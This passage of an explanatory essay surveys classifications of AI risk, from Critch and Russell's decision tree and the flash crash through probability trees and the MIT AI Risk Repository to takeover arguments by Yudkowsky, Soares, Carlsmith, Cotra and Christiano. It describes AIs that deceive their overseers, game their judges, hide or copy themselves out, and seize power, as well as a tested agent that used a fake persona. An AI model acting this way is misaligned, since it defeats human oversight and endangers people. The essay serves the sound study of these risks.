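The remedies differ by type. For Type 2, Critch and Russell want AI systems that take account of how many copies of them are running. Advice that is harmless from one chatbot, such as going to Central Park for lunch, can create a dangerous crowd when a million copies give it. For Type 3, they want developers to measure whether people benefit from a product separately from how much they use it. Type 4 calls for laws, outside audits, and AI systems that auditors can understand. Against criminals, Critch and Russell suggest a cryptographic technique that would stop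 anyone from removing a program's safety check, though they say it is still too inefficient to be practical. For states, they suggest AI that helps rivals negotiate treaties, which they call a long shot.

### Harm with nobody in charge

The question about a unified group comes first because all the later questions are about "the creators", and those questions may have no single answer if the technology came from many parties with different aims. Critch and Russell point out that a 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was not exhaustive because it presumed that a system's creators shared one intention. Their own tree first separates out the cases with no unified group as Type 1, which they describe as a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything.

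Their real example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which the trading algorithms of many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines the trading records. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading increased. High-frequency traders, whose computers act within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts at first but sold aggressively as buyers grew scarce. The futures lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the futures more than recovered their loss over the next 23 minutes.

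Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Critch and Russell credit human intervention with undoing the damage, but in the futures market the fall was too fast for anyone to debate a response, and it ended with a pause that people had programmed in advance.

Even this textbook case of diffuse responsibility involved a wrongdoer. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a press release from the US futures regulator, Sarao admitted that on the day of the crash he had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel. His program ran for more than four hours. Its orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book and contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. The crash probably still belongs in Type 1, since Sarao was hardly the person primarily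 accountable for algorithms that so many firms had built. But that depends on what "primarily" means, and someone else might weigh his part differently. A yes-or-no question can classify every case only if people agree on the answer.

Critch and Russell use a story about a "production web" to show how the same pattern could threaten all of humanity. Software companies start to sell "management assistants", which study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff. One company develops a version that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first this goes well. Goods get cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance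 pay to retire. Firms that keep humans involved can't match the prices of their automated rivals, so they automate too or go out of business.

Automated firms prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Gradually some of them form a web that needs nothing from outside companies. Each firm pursues a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the firms are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, the web meets people's basic needs and is too well protected to stop. It uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people manage to shut it down and endure decades of hardship. At worst, they go to war with the firms or die out before they can organise a response.

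In Critch and Russell's analysis, the decisive step comes when automated firms can sustain themselves by trading with each other. A firm that needs human workers and customers has a commercial reason to keep people alive and well, and at this point it loses that reason. This step is also the most open to doubt, because the firms still have human owners and operate in countries with laws and police, and the scenario assumes that owners and authorities do very little for years. Critch and Russell respond by citing the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate, and some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. The comparisons make it plausible that dependence can outlast its benefits, but people ran both industries throughout. Critch and Russell propose that governments test algorithms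 much as they test food and drugs, and that some institution monitor the automated economy as a whole, including whether people could still shut it down.

### Complete but not always clear

Critch and Russell think an exhaustive decision tree is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They don't treat completeness as proof of quality, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day would also be complete.

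By that standard, their tree does well with the production web but less well with misaligned superintelligence, the scenario it was meant to supplement. That scenario has no leaf of its own. It falls under Type 3 if the system's creators thought it safe, and under Type 4, "wilful indifference", if they expected a substantial risk and went ahead. In 2023 leading AI executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a takeover by one of their companies' systems might count as Type 4 however much the company had spent on safety.

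The terrorist who uses someone else's model also fits the tree badly. Its questions are about a technology's creators, and a company whose chatbot helps to start a pandemic didn't intend to harm anyone. Read literally, the tree puts the case in one of the first four types. Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 includes delivery drones that criminals convert to carry explosives, and they list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. The case belongs somewhere in the tree, but careful readers could disagree about which type it is.

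Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman later drew a simpler tree in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies only omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans. An omnicide is unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise, it is classified by whether a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system intended to kill, so rogue AI now has its own category. These categories overlap because several parties may have wanted to kill, so each scenario goes into the first category that fits. If a government starts a war of extermination and its AI then turns on the survivors, the case counts as omnicide by a state. This rule prevents double counting, but it makes the probability assigned to each category depend on the order of the list.

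### Putting probabilities on the branches

None of these trees contains numbers. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of collaborative research projects, built a tree that lets people enter their own. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that people in AI disagree about almost everything to do with the risk, including its size, with estimates of the chance of extinction ranging from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. The team wanted a framework that all of them could use, a requirement it called "worldview independence". It decided that every part of the structure had to be a mathematical statement, because people can agree on little else.

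Users first choose an event, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then has four branching points:

- whether AI makes the event more likely
- if so, whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several
- if from a single AI, whether it has an internal model of the danger, in other words whether it knows what it is doing (a simple missile detection system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation would not)
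- if it does, whether it expects the danger it is causing

Each node combines the chance that a certain kind of world is the real one with the chance of catastrophe in such a world. For the first branching,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(¬A) × P(E|¬A).

Here E is the catastrophe, A is the set of worlds in which AI makes it more likely, and ¬A is the set of all other worlds. P(E|A) is the chance of catastrophe in A worlds.

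In a hypothetical example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI raises the risk. If it does, they think one dominant AI is 40% likely and many AIs 60% likely. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with one dominant AI, 5% with many, and 1% if AI doesn't raise the risk.

| Kind of world | Chance of this world | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
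| One dominant AI | 80% × 40% = 32% | 10% | 3.2 points |
| Many AIs | 80% × 60% = 48% | 5% | 2.4 points |
| AI doesn't raise the risk | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 5.8% |

Because the branches cover every possibility, 5.8% is an estimate of the whole risk rather than a lower bound. But the 5% for many AIs has to cover the production web, an accidental war between automated armies and every route that nobody has imagined. There is no record of past cases to check that figure against, so the user has to guess how much risk the unimagined routes add.

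### Which disagreements matter

If the same person decides that many AIs carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and not 5%, the total rises by 48% × 5 = 2.4 points, to 8.2%. The team's website performs this kind of sensitivity analysis for every input. It calculates the derivative of the total, meaning how fast the total changes as one input changes. In the invented example, raising each input by ten percentage points, with the others fixed, has these effects:

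| Input | Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with many AIs | 5% to 15% | +4.8 points |
| Chance of catastrophe with one dominant AI | 10% to 20% | +3.2 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if AI doesn't raise the risk | 1% to 11% | +2.0 points |
| Chance that AI raises the risk | 80% to 90% | +0.6 points |
| Chance that one AI dominates, if AI raises the risk | 40% to 50% | +0.4 points |

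Changing this person's estimate of whether one AI will dominate would barely affect the total. However, the table doesn't show how uncertain they are about each input, and raising an estimate from 1% to 11% is a far bigger change of mind than raising it from 80% to 90%.

Crux analysis applies the same idea to two people. For each input, the website shows how far one person's total would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's figure. Suppose Ana holds the views above. Ben thinks a world with many AIs is 80% likely and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, while Ana's figures are 60% and 5%. His total is 8.2%. If he convinces her only about the danger of such a world, her total rises to match his, although they still disagree about how likely that world is. If he convinces her only that it is likelier, her total falls to 5.0%, because she thinks worlds with many AIs are safer than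 the alternatives, and the gap between their totals widens. Their crux is therefore how dangerous such a world would be. Herrington notes the odd effect that agreeing on one point can push two people's conclusions further apart.

Users can also enter ranges. In the mode that Herrington recommends, the site treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a simulation that varies the inputs independently. This probably makes the final range too narrow. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to align AI will tend to set both the 10% and the 5% too low, so the errors add up, whereas the simulation assumes that they partly cancel. Jackson and colleagues make the same complaint about AI risk models in general, most of which assume independent inputs, usually without good reason. Modelling the links between inputs takes a lot of work, since five inputs form ten pairs and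 ten inputs form 45.

### What the tree revealed and what it left out

While building the tree, its makers noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must intend the harm it causes. They had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI might cause a catastrophe by mistake, and they now think this is significantly more likely than before. Herrington imagines a chimpanzee reasoning that creatures clever enough to reach the Moon would never be stupid enough to change the climate of their own planet. The comparison doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen, but it weakens the assumption that a very capable AI would not blunder. Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes.

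Some commenters on Herrington's post thought the tree had the wrong branches. One called it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and said the tree lacked questions about whether AI will advance slowly or suddenly, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. Another said their own estimate depended mostly on how difficult alignment is and whether countries agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous development. A third objection was that misaligned superintelligence and specialised AI systems are different risks and should be treated separately.

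The reply was that the branch about internal models exists because "AI" also covers old-fashioned programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and a system that knows what it is doing seems to pose a different kind of danger from one that doesn't. The reply included the concession that a structure for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

A user who cares about the difficulty of alignment can account for it when choosing the 10% and the 5%, so the objections don't show that the arithmetic is wrong. But the most important disagreement then stays hidden inside those two figures, where crux analysis can't find it. The branches also don't distinguish risks by people's intentions. An AI that helps a dictator seize power and an AI that overthrows its makers can end at the same leaf, the one for a single AI that expects the harm it causes.

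More branches would help, but the number of leaves grows quickly. The tree has five leaves, four of them in worlds where AI raises the risk. Splitting each of those four by the first commenter's three questions, with two answers each, would turn them into 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 leaves, and each would need its own probability of catastrophe.

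## Describing risks on several dimensions and cataloguing them

Another approach is to start from a list of risks and record the answers to the same questions for each one. Three extra questions then add only three entries per risk, instead of multiplying the leaves of a tree. Doctors similarly record a patient's age, weight and blood pressure without inventing a category for every combination. This approach loses the completeness of a tree, since describing six risks in detail doesn't reveal a seventh.

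Some researchers think no single division of the risk space is enough. Some of them describe each risk on several dimensions, and others gather as many risks as they can find into a catalogue that people can sort in different ways.

### Two early grids

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause. The cause can be deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, or changes the system makes to itself.

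| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A saboteur alters the software during development | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximise cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People run an AI that they found in a signal from extraterrestrials | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
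| Independently | A system that improves itself develops aims of its own | A system pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over |

Most safety research at the time was about poor design. Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice was worse and harder to defend against, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of flaw. The grid doesn't support this or any other ranking, since it gives cosmic rays and misaligned goals equal space. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that he meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, however likely or severe.

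Yampolskiy conceded that most problems could go in several cells, and put each where he thought it most likely to occur. He called the line between before and after deployment very blurry for an AI that keeps improving itself. The grid also has no axis for the number of systems involved. He mentioned that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each one is safe, but had to put this under "independently", the same category as a single system that turns against its makers.

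*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers only catastrophes that would end civilisation or kill everyone. It sorts them by how powerful the AI is and by whether the agency involved is that of people, the AI, both together, many agents or none. Turchin and Denkenberger chose power because it roughly tracks time, and so shows how long people have to prepare. Agency shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

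They argue that the main dangers change with the level of AI. Narrow AI may outperform people at particular tasks, but it still depends on people, so the danger comes mostly from how they use it. A bioterrorist might use it to work out the deadliest genomes, or a military computer virus might spread out of control and shut down the power and food supply.

Turchin and Denkenberger use "young AI" for a system that is somewhat more capable than most humans and has begun to improve itself, but that its owners could still switch off and a rival AI could overtake. Because a young AI must survive before it can do anything else, they expect one that wants only to make paperclips and one that is truly benevolent to behave almost identically. Either might hide on the internet and gather resources. A less scrupulous one might provoke a nuclear crisis so that its makers release it to help. Their behavior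 would fully diverge only at the "mature" stage, when an AI has taken over the world and can freely pursue its final goals.

If they are right, a safeguard designed for one level may be useless at another. They doubt, for example, that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help with narrow AI. They also used the grid to look for "orphaned" risks, which someone once described but researchers no longer discuss, sometimes only because other risks are more fashionable.

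The levels are based on the assumption that AI grows steadily more powerful until one system starts to improve itself and far surpasses the others. Real systems have not followed this order. The AI agents that Bengio says had escaped containment by September 2026 did so without such a takeoff, whereas the grid includes examples of a misaligned AI acting on its own only after it has passed human level.

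### Seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks on seven dimensions. "Catastrophic" here means widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The paper examines six risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
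- gradual loss of control
- environmental damage, mainly from the energy that data centres use
- conflict between states that are racing to develop AI

Leading developers already test their models for capabilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin added the other three because they have different profiles and because more people now consider them credible.

The competency dimension is about whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. Linearity is about whether causes follow one another in a simple sequence or feed back on each other, as when a small disruption in a tightly optimised supply chain spreads until the whole chain collapses. Reach separates harm that falls mainly on those involved in an activity from harm that spills over to outsiders. Order separates direct effects from knock-on effects. If AI causes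 mass unemployment, for example, the political unrest that follows is a second-order effect.

The table compares the profiles of CBRN misuse and gradual loss of control, with some of the remedies that Chin links to each dimension.

| Dimension | CBRN misuse | Gradual loss of control | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional | If intentional, checks on who the customers are; if not, clearer accountability and analysis of past failures |
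| Competency | Competent | Variable | If competent, tests of what the AI can do; if not, work on making it trustworthy |
| Entity (who causes the harm) | Humans | Variable | If humans, capability tests; if AI, systems that don't act on their own, and ways to monitor those that do |
| Polarity (how many agents) | Single agent | Multi-agent | If multi-agent, maps of how the agents interact |
| Linearity | Linear | Non-linear | If linear, traditional risk management; if not, methods that analyse the whole system |
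| Reach | Internalised | Internalised | If it spills over, assessments of the impact on outsiders |
| Order | First-order | Variable | If second-order, evaluation of AI in real-world use |

The entries for gradual loss of control come from Chin's detailed discussion. The paper's summary table instead calls this risk competent and first-order.

The two risks call for different measures on intent, polarity and linearity. Anyone who thinks of a new risk can answer the same seven questions to get a first list of measures to consider.

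But that list may be short. Chin has no separate remedies for risks that are single-agent, internalised or first-order, so three of the seven entries for CBRN misuse add no remedies to it, and two of the others add the same capability tests. For gradual loss of control, three entries are "variable", which leaves the choice of remedy open.

Some entries are also debatable. Chin classes the reach of CBRN misuse as "internalised", but "externalised" seems to fit the paper's own definition better, because nearly everyone who dies in an engineered pandemic is a bystander. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that other useful ones may be missing.

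### From hazard to harm

Two risks can have similar profiles and still need different responses. Chin notes that an authoritarian state's use of AI for surveillance has a profile similar to that of CBRN misuse but comes about very differently. Checks on customers do little good when the state is both customer and regulator. A profile also doesn't describe the sequence of steps leading to harm, so it doesn't show when to intervene.

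To fill this gap, Chin traces a pathway for each risk from a hazard to an event and its consequences. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, which a malicious person uses to design and produce a dangerous agent. The event is the release of that agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers can act at the start of the pathway by limiting what the tool can do, and health authorities can act near the end by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin compares this scenario with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and dry the spores. The fear is that AI will make such attacks possible for people with less knowledge and fewer resources.

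For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. In Chin's scenario, companies adopt AI widely, workers lose their jobs, and eventually people can't afford basic necessities. Intervening early is hard because the hazard is useful AI, which most people want. Most measures therefore come later, a difference in timing that the profile alone would not have shown. They concern how society adopts AI and how people without work meet their needs.

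The format suits sudden harm better than slow harm. Replacing workers over many years is an "event" only in a loose sense, and Chin says that no single event triggers environmental damage. Each pathway also follows only one scenario and includes no probabilities. People can be disempowered while living in comfort, but the pathway for gradual loss of control includes only lost jobs and income, so a reader might wrongly conclude that a generous welfare system would solve the problem.

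### Building a catalogue

Chin selected six risks from the literature. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues instead built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database meant to include every risk in the existing general classifications. *The AI Risk Repository* (2026) explains their method.

They searched academic databases in April 2024, followed up references and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 17,288 records. As the researchers marked abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, software learned from their decisions and moved those likely to be relevant to the front of the queue, so the team could stop after 7,945. The software placed one of four papers the team already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue, but after they switched to a different model, that paper was among the first two. Forty-three documents met their criteria.

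Slattery and colleagues copied the categories and subcategories from each document into a database, keeping the original wording as far as possible. They organised them using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to sort their material with an existing classification, revise it where the material doesn't fit, and repeat until it does. The team did this twice, because some documents dealt with how risks arise and others with the kinds of harm that result.

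For causes, they started from Yampolskiy's grid. The people sorting the risks found "cause" too vague, so they replaced it with separate questions about who causes the harm and whether it is intended. The final version has three variables:

- entity: human, AI or other
- intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- timing: before deployment, after deployment or other

Here "intentional" means that the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the goal is a person's or an AI system's.

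For harms, they started from a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. None of its six areas suited an AI that pursues its own goals, so the team added a seventh. The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. They now contain 24 subdomains, which are the risks that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate.

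The catalogue has grown quickly. The first version had more than 700 risks, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. The team added 22 frameworks by March 2025 and nine more by that December. Those nine added about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

Having two classifications lets users separate risks that either one alone would combine. The subdomain on the centralisation of power, for example, covers both a totalitarian regime that uses AI to control its citizens and people who can't afford AI. About 35% of its entries describe intentional human action. Someone worried about coups could begin with those and set aside the entries about unequal access.

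### Gaps in the existing frameworks

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported at the launch that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. In the 2026 version, the broadest framework covers 20 of the 24 subdomains and the typical one covers eight. The table shows how often some of the subdomains appear.

| Subdomain | Share of frameworks | Share of all risks in the catalogue |
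|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | 7% | 3% |
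| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% | under 1% |

Only five frameworks discuss interacting AI systems as a separate risk, and two discuss the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues expect the risks of interaction to matter more as AI systems become more autonomous.

About as many entries attribute the risk to AI systems (42%) as to people (38%), and intended and unintended harm account for 35% each. Far more entries describe risks that arise after deployment (62%) than before it (13%). Slattery and colleagues warn that this emphasis may lead people to overlook dangers from development, such as an AI that causes harm while its makers are still testing it.

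The catalogue broadly matches Chin's two profiles. In the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons, 76% of the entries attribute the risk to people and 85% describe intentional harm. In the subdomain on loss of human agency, half of the entries attribute the risk to neither people nor AI alone, and almost half leave the intent unclear. It seems authors who write about gradual decline often can't say who is responsible, or don't think any one party is.

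### How far to trust the counts

These numbers measure how often authors mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. Toxic content accounts for a larger share of the catalogue than cyberattacks and weapons, although only about half as many frameworks mention it. This is probably because some authors divide offensive content into many types and list each separately. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is, so the subdomain on fraud can list student plagiarism alongside blackmail.

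The catalogue's 1,725 entries overlap. It lists categories together with their own subcategories, and a risk that appears in ten frameworks can have ten entries. Three of the 74 frameworks come from Weidinger's team and cover similar risks. About 13% of the entries have no domain, because the description was too thin or didn't describe a risk. One entry, for instance, read only "Governance - Regulation".

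The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, so its figures for neglected topics would not include a paper entirely about the welfare of AI systems. The 3% figure therefore shows that general classifications rarely include AI welfare, but it does not measure how much specialists have written about it.

A map can also get a low score without having gaps, because the repository counts the topics that authors name, and an exhaustive map may name very few. Critch and Russell's decision tree is exhaustive, but the repository credits it with only four of the 24 subdomains because the tree is based on accountability and has no heading for misinformation or lost jobs.

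Filing each entry under one domain keeps the totals simple, but disinformation written by AI fits under both misinformation and malicious use, so someone who looks only under misinformation will miss some relevant entries. For most entries, only one person chose the domain, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same one. The categories for causes overlap less, but only because every mixed or unclear case goes into "other", which holds 20% to 30% of entries on each variable.

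None of this stops a company from going through the 24 subdomains as a checklist when it reviews a new product.

### Large-scale risks and their sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller review that covers only large-scale risks to society, which the EU's AI Act calls systemic. Uuk and colleagues searched academic papers in general, while the repository's team looked only for classifications. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and used them to draw up 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They listed the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking the risks or judging how plausible they are.

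Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, from opaque AI systems and biased training data to terrorists' access to AI. This partly answers the question of where competition belongs, because they count "dangerous development races" as a source, while the repository treats competitive dynamics as a subdomain alongside the harms that competition may cause. Their lists of sources and risks overlap, though, since arms races also appear in their description of the security category. Only some of the descriptions connect a source to a particular risk, so a regulator who wanted to reduce one of the 13 risks would still have to work out which of the 50 sources to tackle.

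Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually build up gradually, as climate change does, and seldom have a single source. This partly follows from the definition of systemic risk, because harms to a whole society are often cumulative. The conclusion also describes most of their categories, which may not account for most of the danger. Their warfare category, for example, includes biological weapons, and a single engineered pandemic could kill more people than several of the slower risks combined.

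## Two opposed cases for narrowing the map: loss of control, and AI as normal technology

Catalogues of AI risks list each risk separately, whether it threatens a few users or everyone alive. Two groups of researchers think such broad lists are a poor guide to priorities, for opposite reasons. One group believes losing control of misaligned AI outweighs everything else on the list. The other thinks catastrophic misalignment is the most doubtful entry, and that the rest resemble the harms of electricity, cars and the internet, which societies have learned to manage.

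### Why one risk might outweigh the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, make the first case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument concerns superintelligence built with anything like current methods. In outline:

1. Engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do.
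2. Training on hard problems favours systems that pursue goals tenaciously, because they solve more problems.
3. The resulting goals differ from the ones the developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners without calories.
4. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve without humans, who use resources and might switch the system off or build a rival.
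5. A superintelligence would win the conflict, probably by means nobody had thought of.
6. Developers get only one try. They can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak summarises in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Sable manipulates its own training to reinforce its misaligned desires and smuggles out copies of itself. It then creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources. Eventually it makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop anyone, anywhere, from building such a system.

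If they are right, solving the other problems wouldn't help. Vetting users keeps AI away from terrorists, and constitutional limits keep a president from using it against opponents. Both measures affect who gives the AI orders, which makes no difference if it follows nobody's orders. It also wouldn't help if a well-meaning company built superintelligence first, because everyone would still die.

How far this argument goes depends on the probability of a takeover. Let p be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, and q the chance of some other AI catastrophe if it doesn't. The total risk is

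p + (1 − p) × q.

Suppose p, the probability of takeover, is 90%, and q, the probability of another catastrophe if there is no takeover, is 20%. The total risk is then 92%. Eliminating every other risk lowers it only to 90%, whereas halving p lowers it to 56%. But if p is 5%, the total is 24%, and eliminating the other risks cuts it to 5%, while eliminating takeover leaves 20%. So someone who thinks takeover is unlikely can accept that it would make all other problems irrelevant and still spend most of their effort on those problems.

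The formula also leaves out some connections. An engineered pandemic could come before any superintelligence. Competition between companies makes a takeover more likely, so reducing competition also lowers p.

The third and sixth steps are the easiest to dispute. Developers can test and correct a model throughout training, whereas nothing checked what people wanted as they evolved. The natural reply is the sixth step, that good results on weak systems may not carry over to a system that could defeat its makers. This reply is most convincing if capabilities jump suddenly. If they grow gradually, developers may see partial failures before any system is strong enough to take over.

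### Where less certain researchers differ

In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team compared several accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* covers a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the argument into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
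|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands the value of power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
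| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two claims certain but keeps his original figures for the other four gets about 10%. If they instead give each of those four claims 95%, they get 81%. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Yudkowsky and Soares's view therefore comes from the third, fourth and fifth claims, which concern how hard alignment is, whether failures lead to power-seeking, and whether people can contain it.

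The DeepMind team liked the breakdown because it shows where people disagree. But they suspected that multiplying the probabilities of so many claims makes the result too low, since people hesitate to assign nearly 100% to any of them.

The team published their own consensus threat model in a companion post. They expected developers to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling up existing kinds of model and training them on human feedback, without many more fundamental breakthroughs. Two kinds of error could then give a system the wrong goal. One is specification gaming, where flawed feedback rewards unwanted behaviour. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is correct but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations seen in training. In their scenario, the system plans ahead, seeks power because power helps with its goal, and behaves well while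 people can still correct it. Developers don't notice, and important decision-makers fail to respond to the warning signs.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose account is also in the review, explains why developers can learn so little from the good behaviour. In her account, a company trains a model called Alex on many tasks and rewards it when human judges approve. Alex learns that it is an AI in training and what its judges look for. An honest Alex and one that merely wants high scores then behave almost identically, because both give the judges what they want, and they diverge only when human control slips.

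The consensus came from people who already worked on alignment, and its purpose was to help them choose research projects. They compared routes to misalignment with one another but did not weigh misalignment against engineered pandemics or coups. They also listed the limited evidence so far of AI systems seeking power as a weakness of one account.

### Christiano's warning

Another account in the review came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback and later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with the point he considered most important, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years.

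Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone survived, because it would end human self-determination. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down.

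He gave more figures a few days later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he puts the risk of takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. Without such a slowdown, he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year. If takeover requires superintelligence, these last two figures imply a chance of takeover well over 30% if superintelligence arrives within the year. That is a very high risk, but far below the near certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares see.

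*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

Christiano's argument covers fewer risks than a general map, but it still depends on some of the others. In the interview he worries that spies could steal a company's models or research secrets. Because of theft and competition, the company could then no longer make the world safer by slowing down, even if it saw its own systems going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets.

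His numbers are personal judgements about an event that has never happened. Part of his evidence was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code during the test and used a fake persona to win over the software's maintainer. How much such behaviour supports a forecast of takeover depends on what the agent was trying to achieve.

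### Bounded misalignment

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but was writing for himself, accepts that current models are misaligned and can lie, disobey instructions and cheat on tests. He argues that their misalignment is "bounded", because when a model fails at a task, the failure is still related to that task. The model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss the point, or it may finish the task by breaking rules that any user would have wanted it to respect. He says models generally don't pretend to work on one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own.

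Barak's example of a capable model is an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. He concludes that such a model can clearly make and carry out long-term plans, so if long-term planning alone led to scheming, one might expect to see more scheming by now.

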